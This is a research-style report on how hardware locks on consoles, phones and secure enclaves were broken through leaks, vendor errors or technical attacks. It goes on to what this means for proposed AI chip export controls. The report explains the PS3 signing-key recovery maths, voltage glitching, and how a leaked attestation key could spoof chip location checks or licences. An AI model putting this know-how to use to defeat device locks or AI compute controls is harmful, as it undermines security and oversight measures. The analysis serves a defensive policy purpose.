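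The accusations against NDS returned in March 2012, when the BBC programme *Panorama* interviewed Lee Gibling, who had run a piracy website called The House of Ill Compute. Gibling said NDS had paid him up to £60,000 a year, according to TV Technology's *NDS hits back against BBC over hacking*. He also said NDS had supplied codes for the cards of the British broadcaster ONdigital and encouraged him to spread them. According to Advanced Television's *NDS denies BBC pay-TV hack claims* (2012), NDS agreed that it had taken over the site but said it had used it to catch hackers.

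The verdict means that EchoStar failed to prove its case. It did not settle what happened to the Canal+ or ONdigital cards, which remains disputed. Even if the claims were true, a competitor that extracted code from a card it had bought and then published the code would have carried out a technical attack, rather than exposed a leak from the card's maker.

### Apple's iBoot code

In 2016 a junior Apple employee copied the source code of iBoot, the program that checks and starts the iPhone's operating system. Motherboard's *How a Low-Level Apple Employee Leaked Some of the iPhone's Most Sensitive* (2018) also calls the employee an intern. Friends who worked on jailbreaks had asked for the code for their research, and the employee reportedly had no grievance against Apple. The employee shared the iBoot code, internal tools and other code with five people.

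About a year later, a member of the group gave the code to someone else. By the autumn of 2017, people unconnected to the original friends were showing off screenshots of it in an online chat group. Someone then posted a link on Reddit, but an automatic moderator removed it and few people noticed. In February 2018, another anonymous user put the code on GitHub, where it quickly attracted attention. MacRumors (2018) reported that Apple had it removed with a copyright complaint.

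This history comes from anonymous sources, some of whom had received the stolen code and had reason to present themselves as careful. Motherboard supported their account with messages and screenshots from the time, so the theft itself is well documented. Nobody could say exactly how the code spread after it left the group.

Apple responded that the security of its products did not depend on keeping source code secret. The leaked iOS 9 code was two years old by then, but it could still help people find flaws that remained in later versions. One of the original recipients feared that others would use it to attack iPhone users. Like the development iPhones, the leak could assist a technical attack.

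### Atari and the 10NES program

Reading the design of a simpler lock could be enough to break it. The Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a 1980s games console, contained a chip that exchanged signals with a matching chip in each approved cartridge. Both chips ran a program called 10NES, and the console would not run a game unless the cartridge sent the right signals. This let Nintendo charge other companies for the right to sell games, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of Am. Inc*.

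Atari Games began trying to imitate the lock in 1986. Its engineers first listened to the signals between the chips, then dissolved the chips' layers with chemicals and read the program under a microscope. Neither method gave them enough information to copy the lock. In December 1987 Atari bought a licence that limited it to five new games a year and kept each game off other companies' consoles for two years.

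Nintendo had deposited a copy of the 10NES source code with the US Copyright Office when it registered its copyright. The office could give a copy to a lawyer who needed it for a lawsuit. In early 1988 Atari's lawyer claimed that Nintendo's program was the subject of a case in California in which Atari was a defendant. There was no such case, and Nintendo did not sue Atari for infringement until November 1989.

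Atari's engineers went back to the chips and used the source code to correct their earlier mistakes. They then wrote their own program, Rabbit, for a different and faster processor. They had to add pauses so that its signals would reach the console at the right times. Atari could now sell cartridges without Nintendo's permission.

Atari's Rabbit program was written differently from Nintendo's, but Judge Rader (1992) pointed out in *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc* that it included the equivalent of instructions Nintendo had removed from its cartridge chips in 1987. These suggested copying because they weren't needed to unlock the console. Atari said it had included them in case Nintendo's later consoles checked for them, but the court did not accept this as an excuse.

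The court upheld an order that stopped Atari from using Nintendo's program. It also ruled that Atari could lawfully have studied chips it had bought, as long as it copied no more than it needed to understand them, but that it could not lawfully use a copy obtained by deception. The Copyright Office had already changed its form in 1991 to require more details and supporting documents.

A lower court ruled in 1993 that copyright did not cover the signals themselves, but that Rabbit had infringed a Nintendo patent. The companies settled in March 1994, according to Patent Arcade's *Case*.

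Atari got the source code by lying to the Copyright Office, which had a legitimate copy, so this was a leak. It was probably decisive, since Atari had already failed twice without the code, though more work on the chips might eventually have succeeded. The NES only required a cartridge to behave like an approved one, which the source code showed how to do, whereas an iPhone checks for a signature made with a key that stays at the vendor.

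### Selling a service and releasing a secret

Fahd and Khudaverdyan needed repeated access because each unlock opened only one phone, while Serebryany and the Apple employee needed access only long enough to copy some files. The dates give no evidence that companies noticed the repeated unlocking sooner than the copying.

| Case | Misuse began | First known response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
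| AT&T unlocks | Summer 2012 | AT&T found malware around October 2013 | The scheme continued until 2017 |
| T-Mobile unlocks | August 2014 | T-Mobile ended the shop's contract in June 2017 | The fraud continued for two more years |
| DirecTV documents | September 2002 | Arrest in January 2003 | Guilty plea in April 2003 |
| iBoot code | 2016 | Copyright complaint in February 2018, though an employee said Apple knew earlier | Copies remained with people who had downloaded them |
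| 10NES source code | Early 1988 | Nintendo's infringement suit in November 1989 | Court order against Atari, then a settlement |

Insiders who sell unlocks leave evidence in different places from those who copy files. A company records every unlock and who requested it, so an unusual number from one call centre can reveal a paid insider. The seller also has to advertise and collect money, which gives investigators a website and bank accounts to follow. A person who copies a file once may leave only a single log entry, which can look like normal work. The iBoot code could circulate for a year because the first recipients wanted to keep it private. DirecTV's documents, by contrast, had appeared on public websites and led to an arrest within months.

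These five cases are a poor guide to how often insiders escape detection. All of them became public, and four went to court. A worker who unlocked a few phones for friends, or shared a design with someone who never published it, would probably not appear in any of these sources.

A network can stop an unlocking service by closing the accounts involved and changing its approval system. AT&T's new system disrupted Fahd's first method, although the malware later bypassed it. Stopping the service prevents further losses, but it does not bring back phones that have already moved to another network.

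Closing an account does not take back a design that has already been published. The design may become less useful with age, as the first people to receive the iBoot code said they had hoped. Otherwise the vendor has to change the product. EchoStar could afford to issue new cards, at roughly $10 each, because subscribers could swap a card without replacing the receiver. Nintendo's lock, however, was inside consoles that people already owned. Nintendo could sue Atari because Atari was a known company selling cartridges in shops, but suing thousands of anonymous people with a copy of the code would have been much harder.

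## How common leaks and errors were compared with technical attacks

The cases so far cannot show how often leaks and vendor errors break hardware locks, because most of them are known for the leak or error. A fair comparison with technical attacks requires a group of locks chosen for another reason and a record of how each was broken. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

The closest comparison is a table in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, a 2010 post on the blog pagetable.com. It covers 13 devices, mostly consoles and Apple products, and lists their security measures, how long hackers took to get in, what the hackers wanted and the side effects. It has no column for whether the hackers found a flaw or obtained something from inside the company. *Console Hacking 2010*, fail0verflow's talk on the PlayStation 3 that December, used an updated version of the table (bushing, marcan and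 colleagues, 2010).

The locks lasted from one day on the iPad to about four years on the PlayStation 3. The blog post attributes the PlayStation 3's long survival mainly to a lack of motive. Sony had let owners install Linux, so hobbyists had little reason to attack the console until a slimmer model dropped that option in September 2009. The slides give a time of 12 months when measured from that change. A lock may therefore last a long time because it is strong or because few people have tried to break it.

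### The consoles and the counting rules

Game consoles are a good group to count because there are few of them, nearly all have attracted hackers, and hobbyists have written up the results. *Breaking the console*, by the embedded systems engineer Prado, describes 17 consoles with locks, starting with the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES). Adding the Switch 2 makes 18. Prado chose the consoles to show how console security developed, regardless of whether a leak was involved. The list omits the Wii U and handhelds such as the PSP, whose lock was broken by a technical attack.

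The table below records each console's first public break, meaning the first method that let outsiders run games or programs the maker had not approved. A leak or vendor error counts as decisive if that method would have failed without it, and as helpful if it only saved time. A break counts as technical if the histories describe an attack and mention no leak or error. "Undated" means neither Prado nor the 2010 tables give a date.

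| Console | Launch | First public break | Decisive route | Leak or vendor error that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1985 | 1988 or 1989 | Leak: Atari's copy of the source code | The same leak |
| Super NES | 1990 | Undated | Technical: lock chip cloned or bypassed | None reported |
| PlayStation | 1994 | Within a year | Technical: added chips imitated the disc's signal | None reported |
| Saturn | 1994 | July 2016 for a full bypass | Technical: study of the disc check | None reported |
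| Nintendo 64 | 1996 | Undated | Technical: lock chip cloned or bypassed | None reported |
| Dreamcast | 1998 | By August 2000 | Doubtful: theft or reverse engineering | Stolen development software |
| PlayStation 2 | 2000 | Undated | Technical: added chips and disc swapping | None reported |
| GameCube | 2001 | After about 12 months | Technical, with few details | None reported |
| Xbox | 2001 | After about 4 months | Technical: boot code read as it crossed the circuit board | None reported |
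| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 2006 | Technical: altered disc-drive firmware | None reported |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | August 2010 | Technical: USB flaw | Doubtful: two items helped only later breaks |
| Wii | 2006 | After about 1 month | Technical: drive chips, later a flaw in a game | None reported |
| PlayStation 4 | 2013 | Undated | Technical: flaws in the browser and operating system | None reported |
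| Xbox One | 2013 | 2024 in part, boot ROM in 2026 | Technical: operating system flaw, then a glitch | None reported |
| Switch | 2017 | 2018 | Technical: boot ROM flaw | None reported |
| PlayStation 5 | 2020 | Undated | Technical: flaws in disc and system software | None reported |
| Xbox Series | 2020 | 2024, in part | Technical: operating system flaw | None reported |
| Switch 2 | 2025 | None by July 2026 | Not broken | Does not apply |

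The evidence is thinnest for the Super NES, Nintendo 64 and GameCube. Prado explains why their protection was weak but does not describe how any of them was first broken.

### Two locks that relied on a secret method

The NES is the clearest case of a decisive leak, because Atari used source code it obtained by deceiving the US Copyright Office. The lock had no secret key, as Prado points out, so anyone who knew its program could build a working chip.

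Other people got past the lock without the code. Some manufacturers sold cartridges that sent a voltage spike to disable the console's chip, and owners found they could cut the chip's pins. Prado doesn't date either method. If the spike cartridges came before Atari's, the first break of the NES was a technical attack.

The Dreamcast is harder to classify. Sega sold its games on GD-ROMs, discs that held about a gigabyte and that only Sega could make. But the console could also start from an ordinary CD, a feature meant for music discs with added multimedia and used by only seven karaoke titles. According to *How the Dreamcast copy protection was defeated* (Sanglard, 2018), Sega's engineers saw the danger and added a second protection. When the console started from a CD, it scrambled the main program as it loaded, so an ordinary program crashed.

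In late 1999 a group called Utopia stole Sega's development software, which included a tool that rearranged a program in advance so that the Dreamcast's scrambling put it back in order. The group could then run its own code from a CD, and used this to copy games off GD-ROMs, at first taking up to 18 hours per game. The copies ran on unmodified consoles. *Dreamcast Hacking* (101bytz, 2000), an article written in August 2000, describes a Utopia boot disc that played them. Sega removed the ability to run programs from CDs from later consoles.

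In Sanglard's account, the theft was decisive because the group's method used the stolen tool. Prado says only that enthusiasts learned to reproduce the scrambling. They could have done this without the theft, since every Dreamcast contained the scrambling routine and the routine had no secret key. If Sanglard is right, the theft certainly saved time, but it is less certain that the break depended on the theft.

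Both locks failed once outsiders knew how they worked. A signature check doesn't have this weakness, which is probably why leaks did less damage to later consoles.

### The PlayStation 3's repeated number

The PlayStation 3 is a doubtful case for a different reason. Its first public break, PSJailbreak, exploited a flaw in the console's USB software. Four months later, fail0verflow revealed a much worse mistake in how Sony signed its software.

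Sony used ECDSA, a standard signature method that needs a new random number, k, for every signature. Each signature consists of two numbers. The first, r, depends only on k. The second is

s = (h + r × d) / k

where h is the file's fingerprint and d is the private signing key. (The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large fixed number.) An outsider knows h, r and s but not k or d, so one signature gives one equation with two unknowns.

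Sony used the same k every time. Two signatures then have the same r, and subtracting one equation from the other removes the private key:

k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

Once k is known, the first equation gives d = (s₁ × k − h₁) / r. Two signed files were enough to calculate d, so nobody had to open a console or steal anything. The hacker George Hotz then published a private key. Sony sued him and later settled. Prado notes that Sony could not easily revoke the key because the console's root of trust depended on it.

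The recovery of the PlayStation 3's signing key could count as a vendor error, since Sony mishandled the signing, or as a technical attack, since outsiders found a flaw and calculated the key from it. It also came after the first break, as did the leaked service program that let owners return to older firmware. The PlayStation 3 therefore appears below only in the counts that include doubtful cases.

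In October 2012 another set of secrets, the lv0 keys, appeared online. The console needed them to unpack firmware updates, according to SiliconANGLE's *PlayStation 3 Low Level Decryption Codes Leaked, Console Hackers Descend* (2012). In GamesIndustry.biz's view, Sony had coped fairly well with the earlier breaks until then. With the lv0 keys, hackers could read new firmware, modify it and look for the keys to newer games.

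Headlines said the PlayStation 3's encryption keys had leaked, and Slashdot's *PS3 Encryption Keys Leaked* said they had been "found and leaked". Because every PlayStation 3 had to decrypt its updates, hackers could in principle have extracted the keys from a console they had bought. "Leaked" probably meant that somebody had published the keys, as with the PlayStation 5 keys.

### The Switch and the Xbox One

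The boot ROM in the Switch's Nvidia chip had a recovery mode that accepted data over USB without properly limiting how much it copied into memory. In 2018 Kate Temkin and the ReSwitched team disclosed that an oversized transfer could overwrite the ROM's working data and make the chip run an outsider's code before it checked any signature. Nintendo could not repair the consoles it had sold and had to wait for a revised chip.

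Finding the bug did not require inside information. In *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, fail0verflow called it so obvious that several people had found it independently. The group published its own exploit partly because it expected another team, or a company selling piracy chips, to release one soon.

The Xbox One held out much longer. It went on sale in November 2013. In March 2026, the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, an attack that TechSpot (2026) called the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* (2026) called it the first hack of the console. That description is too broad, because Prado records public attacks on part of the operating system in 2024.

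Bliss used two brief disturbances of the chip's power supply. The first made the boot ROM skip the steps that set up memory protection, and the second disrupted a copying operation and sent the processor to data that Gaasedelen controlled, according to an account quoted in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026). Finding the right moments took roughly 100,000 to several million restarts, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. Gaasedelen also had to build tools to observe what the chip was doing.

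Glitches have long been used to break hardware locks, from the voltage spikes in NES cartridges to a 2011 attack that made the Xbox 360 skip a fingerprint check. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) describes how researchers used glitches in 2018 to extract protected firmware from car electronics. A glitch can defeat correctly written code, so a lock can be broken even if the vendor avoids every software bug and leak.

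### The shares

Hackers have at least partly broken 17 of the 18 consoles. Doubtful cases count as technical attacks in the low figure below and as leaks or vendor errors in the high figure.

| Part played by a leak or vendor error | Low count | High count |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 1 of 17, or 6% (interval 1–27%) | 3 of 17, or 18% (interval 6–41%) |
| Decisive or helpful | 2 of 17, or 12% (interval 3–34%) | 3 of 17, or 18% (interval 6–41%) |

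The NES is counted in every cell of the table. The Dreamcast is counted in every cell except the first, because the theft helped even if it was not decisive. The PlayStation 3 is included only in the high counts.

The ranges in the table are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a share based on few cases. For a share p of n cases, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

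with z = 1.96. The simpler formula that most textbooks give first would put the lower limit for one case in 17 below zero.

These intervals would be correct if the consoles were independent random draws from a large population of locks, but they are not. Nintendo used versions of the same lock chip in three consoles, and members of one hacking group worked on the Wii, the PlayStation 3 and the Switch. The intervals are useful mainly as a warning against reading much into the difference between 6% and 18%.

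Technical attacks were still the usual route, accounting for 14 of 17 first breaks even on the high count of leaks and errors. Nine of the broken consoles, from the original Xbox onwards, checked signatures on their software. No leak or vendor error was decisive in breaking any of these nine, unless Sony's repeated number counts as a vendor error.

The bunnie studios ranking is very different, with human mistakes first and physical attacks last. It covers attackers in general, most of whom are far away and have to get in through a person or a network. A console's owner has physical access to the hardware and often wants to break the lock, so flaws in the device matter much more on consoles.

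### The other locks

The other locks need a separate list because most are known for a leak or an error, so including them would raise the share of locks broken in those ways.

| Part played by a leak or vendor error | Locks |
|---|---|
| Decisive | Nvidia's limiter on the first RTX 3060 cards; AT&T and T-Mobile network locks; Secure Boot on Windows RT devices; boot checks on the Nokia 6 and Xiaomi Note 5A |
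| Helpful | Film encryption on DVDs; iOS 12.4; AMD's microcode check |
| Possibly helpful | PSP; Nvidia's limiter on later cards |
| Exposure without a known break | Boot Guard on PCs with leaked keys; PCs with PKfail test keys; DirecTV's Period 4 card |
| None known | HDCP |
| Unknown | PlayReady SL3000 certificates |

The list shows that decisive leaks and errors still happen on modern devices. In most of these cases, people obtained something that the device or network would already accept, such as a signed driver, a signed loader or an employee's account, so they did not need to understand the lock's design. Console makers also have signed software and service tools, so consoles could fail in the same way.

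### Attestation on servers and phones

Trusted execution shows a pattern similar to the consoles'. In this protected mode, a processor keeps a program's data secret even from the computer's owner, and uses an attestation key to prove that it is doing so. Cloud companies offer it to customers who do not want to trust the companies' staff.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack announced in October 2025. The researchers placed a small device between a server's memory and its circuit board to record the traffic. The processor encrypts that traffic, but on the machines they studied, the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted text. By recognising repeated values, the researchers worked out a key that Intel's processors use to vouch for attestation keys. They could then sign false reports for any computer.

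Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. The Intel machines they attacked had every security update and full trusted status. They also ran work without protection on a graphics processor while presenting a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer.

Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because its design does not cover physical attacks. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption.

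A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk lists other breaks of trusted execution between 2023 and 2025, all of them technical, including Downfall, CacheWarp and Heckler. It also lists the flaw in AMD's microcode check. A published example key made that attack easier but was not decisive.

The lack of leaks may partly reflect who reports these breaks. University researchers publish flaws they find, and they would have little to publish if an employee had sold a key. Who holds the keys probably matters too. Intel and AMD control the roots of trust for their own processors, whereas Google used to send attestation keys to many phone manufacturers, some of which lost keys.

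Google's public list of revoked phone keys doesn't show how many were lost and how many were extracted, because the reason "key compromise" covers both. The other reasons Google allows are "unspecified," "superseded," "software flaw," and compromise of the certificate authority.

An entry can also include a comment of up to 140 characters. The comment in Google's sample entry is about a key stored on an insecure system, which would point to mishandling. But Google requires neither a reason nor a comment. Counting entries would also give the same weight to a key in one phone and a key shared by a whole batch.

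### How the record could mislead

Published histories can describe a leak as a technical attack. Prado says that Atari "reverse-engineered" Nintendo's chip and does not mention the copy from the Copyright Office. The same history omits the theft from its account of the Dreamcast. A count based on Prado alone would have included no consoles that fell to a leak, and only court records and Sanglard's research changed that result. Other entries marked "none reported" may also have involved leaks, so the true share is more likely to be above these counts than below them.

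Hackers also have different reasons to publish. *Playstation 3 Hacking* argues that most people who broke consoles wanted to run Linux or their own programs, and that piracy was a side effect. Several readers disagreed strongly in the comments, and one who claimed to have written such a hack said piracy had been the real purpose. Hobbyists usually explain their methods in public, but a company that sells piracy devices has a reason to hide its methods and a stronger reason to hide an insider who helped.

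Insiders who sell access are even less likely to become publicly known. The details of the AT&T scheme are public only because of a lawsuit and a prosecution. A similar sale at a console maker could stay secret if the buyers used the access quietly or if a technical break made it unnecessary.

Counting headlines or table entries that contain the word "leak" can cause the opposite error, by including leaks that never happened. The 2010 tables list "leaked keys" as a side effect of hacking the Xbox 360. In a comment under the blog post, a reader called Felix explained that the hack had let people copy certain keys out of their consoles, which cheats then used. Felix Domke had hacked the Xbox 360, so this is probably a first-hand account.

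News coverage also reports exposures that led to no known break, such as the test keys Binarly found in about a tenth of the firmware images it examined. Counting every exposed key would greatly overstate how often leaks and errors led to breaks.

Technical flaws can stay hidden as well. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Intel reported finding all 21 of its 2024 hardware vulnerabilities internally. A vendor can repair such flaws before outsiders learn of them, just as it can replace a lost key before anyone uses it. The same report quotes a hardware security expert who said that researchers had broken every hardware security module (a device built to guard keys) they had obtained. That is one person's recollection, but the console cases also suggest that a determined owner with enough time usually breaks the lock.

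### What AI changes

Almost all the first breaks in the console table happened before AI could find software flaws in large numbers. The number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the 2025 figure, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled.

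These figures cover software in general, and finding a flaw is only the first step in breaking a lock. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly better at exploiting flaws, by about seven months of normal progress, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. For someone attacking a console, exploiting flaws may matter more than finding them, because a flaw is of little use until the attacker can use it to get past all the console's protections.

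The most direct effect should be more technical breaks through ordinary software, such as browsers, disc players and operating systems. That would reduce the share of breaks in which a leak or vendor error is decisive. Boot ROMs are much shorter, so there are fewer places where a flaw could go unnoticed, although one flaw was enough to break the Switch.

AI could also make leaks more useful. A console's software is usually encrypted, so a model cannot search it. Stolen source code, a development unit or a published decryption key removes that obstacle. In the past a few specialists might have spent months reading such material, and AI can now do much of that work. Leaks could therefore help more often, although they could also become less likely to be decisive.

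Vendors have the same AI tools as outsiders and can use them to search their own source code before a product goes on sale. If they do this well, new devices will have fewer flaws for outsiders to find. AI does not make it practical to calculate a properly made signing key, and it does not stop an employee from selling one. On a device with few flaws, a stolen key or a wrongly signed file would be one of the few ways left to break the lock, so the share of breaks in which leaks and errors were decisive could rise.

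The Switch 2 is an early test, though only of one product. It launched in June 2025 and sold 17.37 million units by the end of the year, according to TechInsights' *Nintendo Switches to a Custom NVIDIA Tegra for the Switch 2* (2026), so hackers had plenty of reason to attack it. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch* reported that David Buchanan showed a flaw the day after the launch that let him run code inside an application but gave him no control over the system.

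In July 2026 another Switch 2 exploit appeared that worked offline. Noorali (2026), in *Switch 2*, wrote that the exploit could not run pirated games or modified firmware. Digital Citizen's *Nintendo Switch 2 Gets a New Offline Userland Exploit* found no confirmation that anyone had reached the core of the operating system. By then the Switch 2 had lasted 13 months, about as long as the original Switch. At least for this console, better tools for finding flaws had not yet led to an unusually quick break.

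## Guarding keys and releases, and what proposed AI chip controls depend on

Vendors can make it harder to lose or misuse keys, signed files and employees' access, but each defence stops only some failures. The same defences will matter for AI chips. By early December 2026 the US Congress was close to requiring security checks on exported chips, and researchers had proposed locks that would stop a chip from working without permission.

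### Signing devices

A vendor can keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a sealed device that signs files without releasing the key. FIPS 140, a US government standard, grades how well such devices resist tampering. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) counted only four products with the top grade. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM module. Petrie and Aarne were unsure how well the newer ones would withstand an attack by a state.

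A hardware security module would have kept the Boot Guard keys out of the files that criminals stole from MSI in 2023. But a module running Sony's faulty code would still have exposed the PlayStation 3's signing key, because outsiders calculated that key from the signatures alone.

A module also signs whatever an authorised person submits. Someone who bribes that person, or takes over their account, can obtain signatures on malicious files without seeing the key. But they have to submit a new request for each file, and the module can record every request. This gives the vendor a better chance of noticing the misuse and a list of files to revoke.

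### Test keys and release checks

Engineers may sign test software many times a day and cannot follow a slow procedure each time, so they need a separate test key that devices on sale reject. If Microsoft had signed its Secure Boot debug policy with such a key, retail tablets would have ignored the file when it became public. The factory also has to confirm that finished products reject the test key, because the PKfail computers were sold still accepting one. Separate keys would not have helped Clevo, which leaked the keys its customers' laptops relied on.

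Before releasing a file, the vendor can run a program that searches the finished version for private keys, labels such as "DO NOT TRUST" and code meant only for internal use. That search would probably have stopped the Clevo package, in which some copies of the keys were unencrypted. The vendor can also install the file on an ordinary device and check that the lock still works. Such a test could have caught the fault in Nvidia's driver 470.05, but only on a computer with a monitor attached, because the mining limit still worked without one.

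Release checks don't prevent misuse of a stolen key, because the thief can sign files elsewhere. They also miss undiscovered flaws, like the one in old Windows boot managers that the bootkits BlackLotus and BlackX later exploited. Staff can also skip the checks when a deadline is close. Checks are harder to skip if the signing module rejects any file without a record of passing them.

### Unlocks for one device and a short time

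Limiting each repair permission to one device and a short time would have made leaked copies of the Qualcomm loaders and the PlayStation 3 service program useless on their own. It would not have stopped the AT&T scheme, because each unlock already applied to a single phone, the bribed employees could make as many requests as Fahd wanted, and an unlocked phone stayed unlocked. A daily cap on unlocks per account would have helped more.

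### Requiring several signers

A device can require signatures from several key holders before it accepts an update. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, the chip has a list of approved signers and their public keys. It checks each signature against the update's fingerprint, ignoring signatures from anyone not on the list and repeat signatures from the same signer. It accepts the update once it counts enough valid signatures. Without the rule against repeats, someone who stole one key could supply all the required signatures. An approved update can also change the list, so the other holders can remove someone whose key has leaked.

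Many devices already on sale check for only one signature. For these, the key holders can use a threshold scheme, in which they jointly compute one ordinary signature and nobody ever has the whole key.

An example shows how much this can help. Suppose a key holder has a 2% chance of compromise each year, meaning that an attacker gets the key or can make the holder sign. Over ten years, a single holder's chance of compromise is

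p = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.183

or about 18%. Now suppose there are five holders, each with a separate key, and the device requires signatures from any three. An attacker has to compromise at least three of them. If the holders are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of this:

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.041 + 0.0046 + 0.0002 ≈ 0.046

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five holders are compromised. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four holders, respectively, out of five. The risk falls from about 18% to about 4.6%.

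No holder replaces a key in this example, so an attacker could take one key in the second year and use it with two others in the ninth. If all five holders replaced their keys every year, and devices stopped accepting the old ones, the attacker would need to take three keys in the same year. The ten-year risk would be about 0.08%.

Holders can also lose their keys, which matters more when the device requires many signatures. The table adds a separate 2% yearly chance that each holder loses the key and has no backup.

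| Signatures required | Attacker can sign within ten years | Too few keys left to sign after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 of 3 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.02% | 64% |

These figures depend on the holders failing independently. If all five work for the same company, one manager can pressure them all, and one break-in may reach all their computers. If they bought their modules from the same supplier, one software flaw could expose every key. Adding a 1% yearly chance of an event that exposes all five keys raises the three-of-five risk from 4.6% to 13.7%, which undoes two-thirds of the reduction gained by replacing a single holder.

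Shared signing would have made the Boot Guard keys that somebody posted on GitHub in 2022 useless on their own, provided the other holders had kept their keys elsewhere. It would have helped less at AT&T, where Fahd had bribed several people in the same call centre and could have paid one of them for a second approval. It also doesn't prevent a mistaken release if every signer assumes someone else has tested the file.

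### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location checks

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but officials have no reliable way to tell who has a chip after it leaves the country. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

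The Chip Security Act is meant to catch such cases. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. This was the first time he had signalled support, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the final text of this one had not appeared as of 4 December, so the act was not law and its wording could still change.

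The Chip Security Act might not put a lock on any chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would be enough. Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that inspections should be random because owners who know the date can move evidence beforehand. The Malaysian case supports this argument.

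The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) also reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

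Nvidia has since introduced location checks for some customers. On 30 November it said that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software verifies chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and communication delays.

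Fleet Intelligence is therefore a monitoring tool rather than a lock. A smuggler has no reason to run it, so it will probably be most useful for noticing when a registered customer's chips stop reporting or appear in the wrong place.

### What a leak would allow

Location checks that use delays depend on an attestation key. A server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay gives a maximum distance:

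d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time for the round trip. A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the machine that answered is within 1,500 kilometres. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of under $1 million over several years.

The chip has to sign its reply, because otherwise any nearby computer could answer for it. But the delay in the reply shows only where the key is, so someone with a copy of the key could answer from a cheap computer in Malaysia while the chip ran in China.

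Offline licensing would stop a chip from working without permission. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design that chip makers could add through a firmware update. A regulator signs a small file that allows one named chip a set amount of work, such as 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under a week. The firmware checks the signature, rejects licences the chip has already used, and halts the chip when the allowance runs out.

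An outsider who obtained the regulator's private key could write licences for any chip, and one who obtained the chip maker's firmware signing key could remove the licence check. Breaking into a server that only distributes licences would achieve less, since each licence names one chip. But someone who controlled the system that requests signatures could order new licences for as long as their access lasted, much as Fahd did with AT&T's unlocks.

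*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the licence check into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small security blocks would each control an essential function. Each block would generate a random number and enable its function only after receiving a licence signed for that number. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A leaked firmware key would not unlock the blocks, because they do not rely on the firmware, but a leaked licence-signing key would unlock every block that accepts its signatures.

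A more flexible design, FlexHEG, puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the chip would sign verifiable claims with a private key, and the second processor could also enforce rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could have the power to set those rules.

| What leaks | Proposals that depend on it | What outsiders could do |
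|---|---|---|
| One chip's attestation key | Location checks by signed reply; FlexHEG claims | Make false reports in that chip's name |
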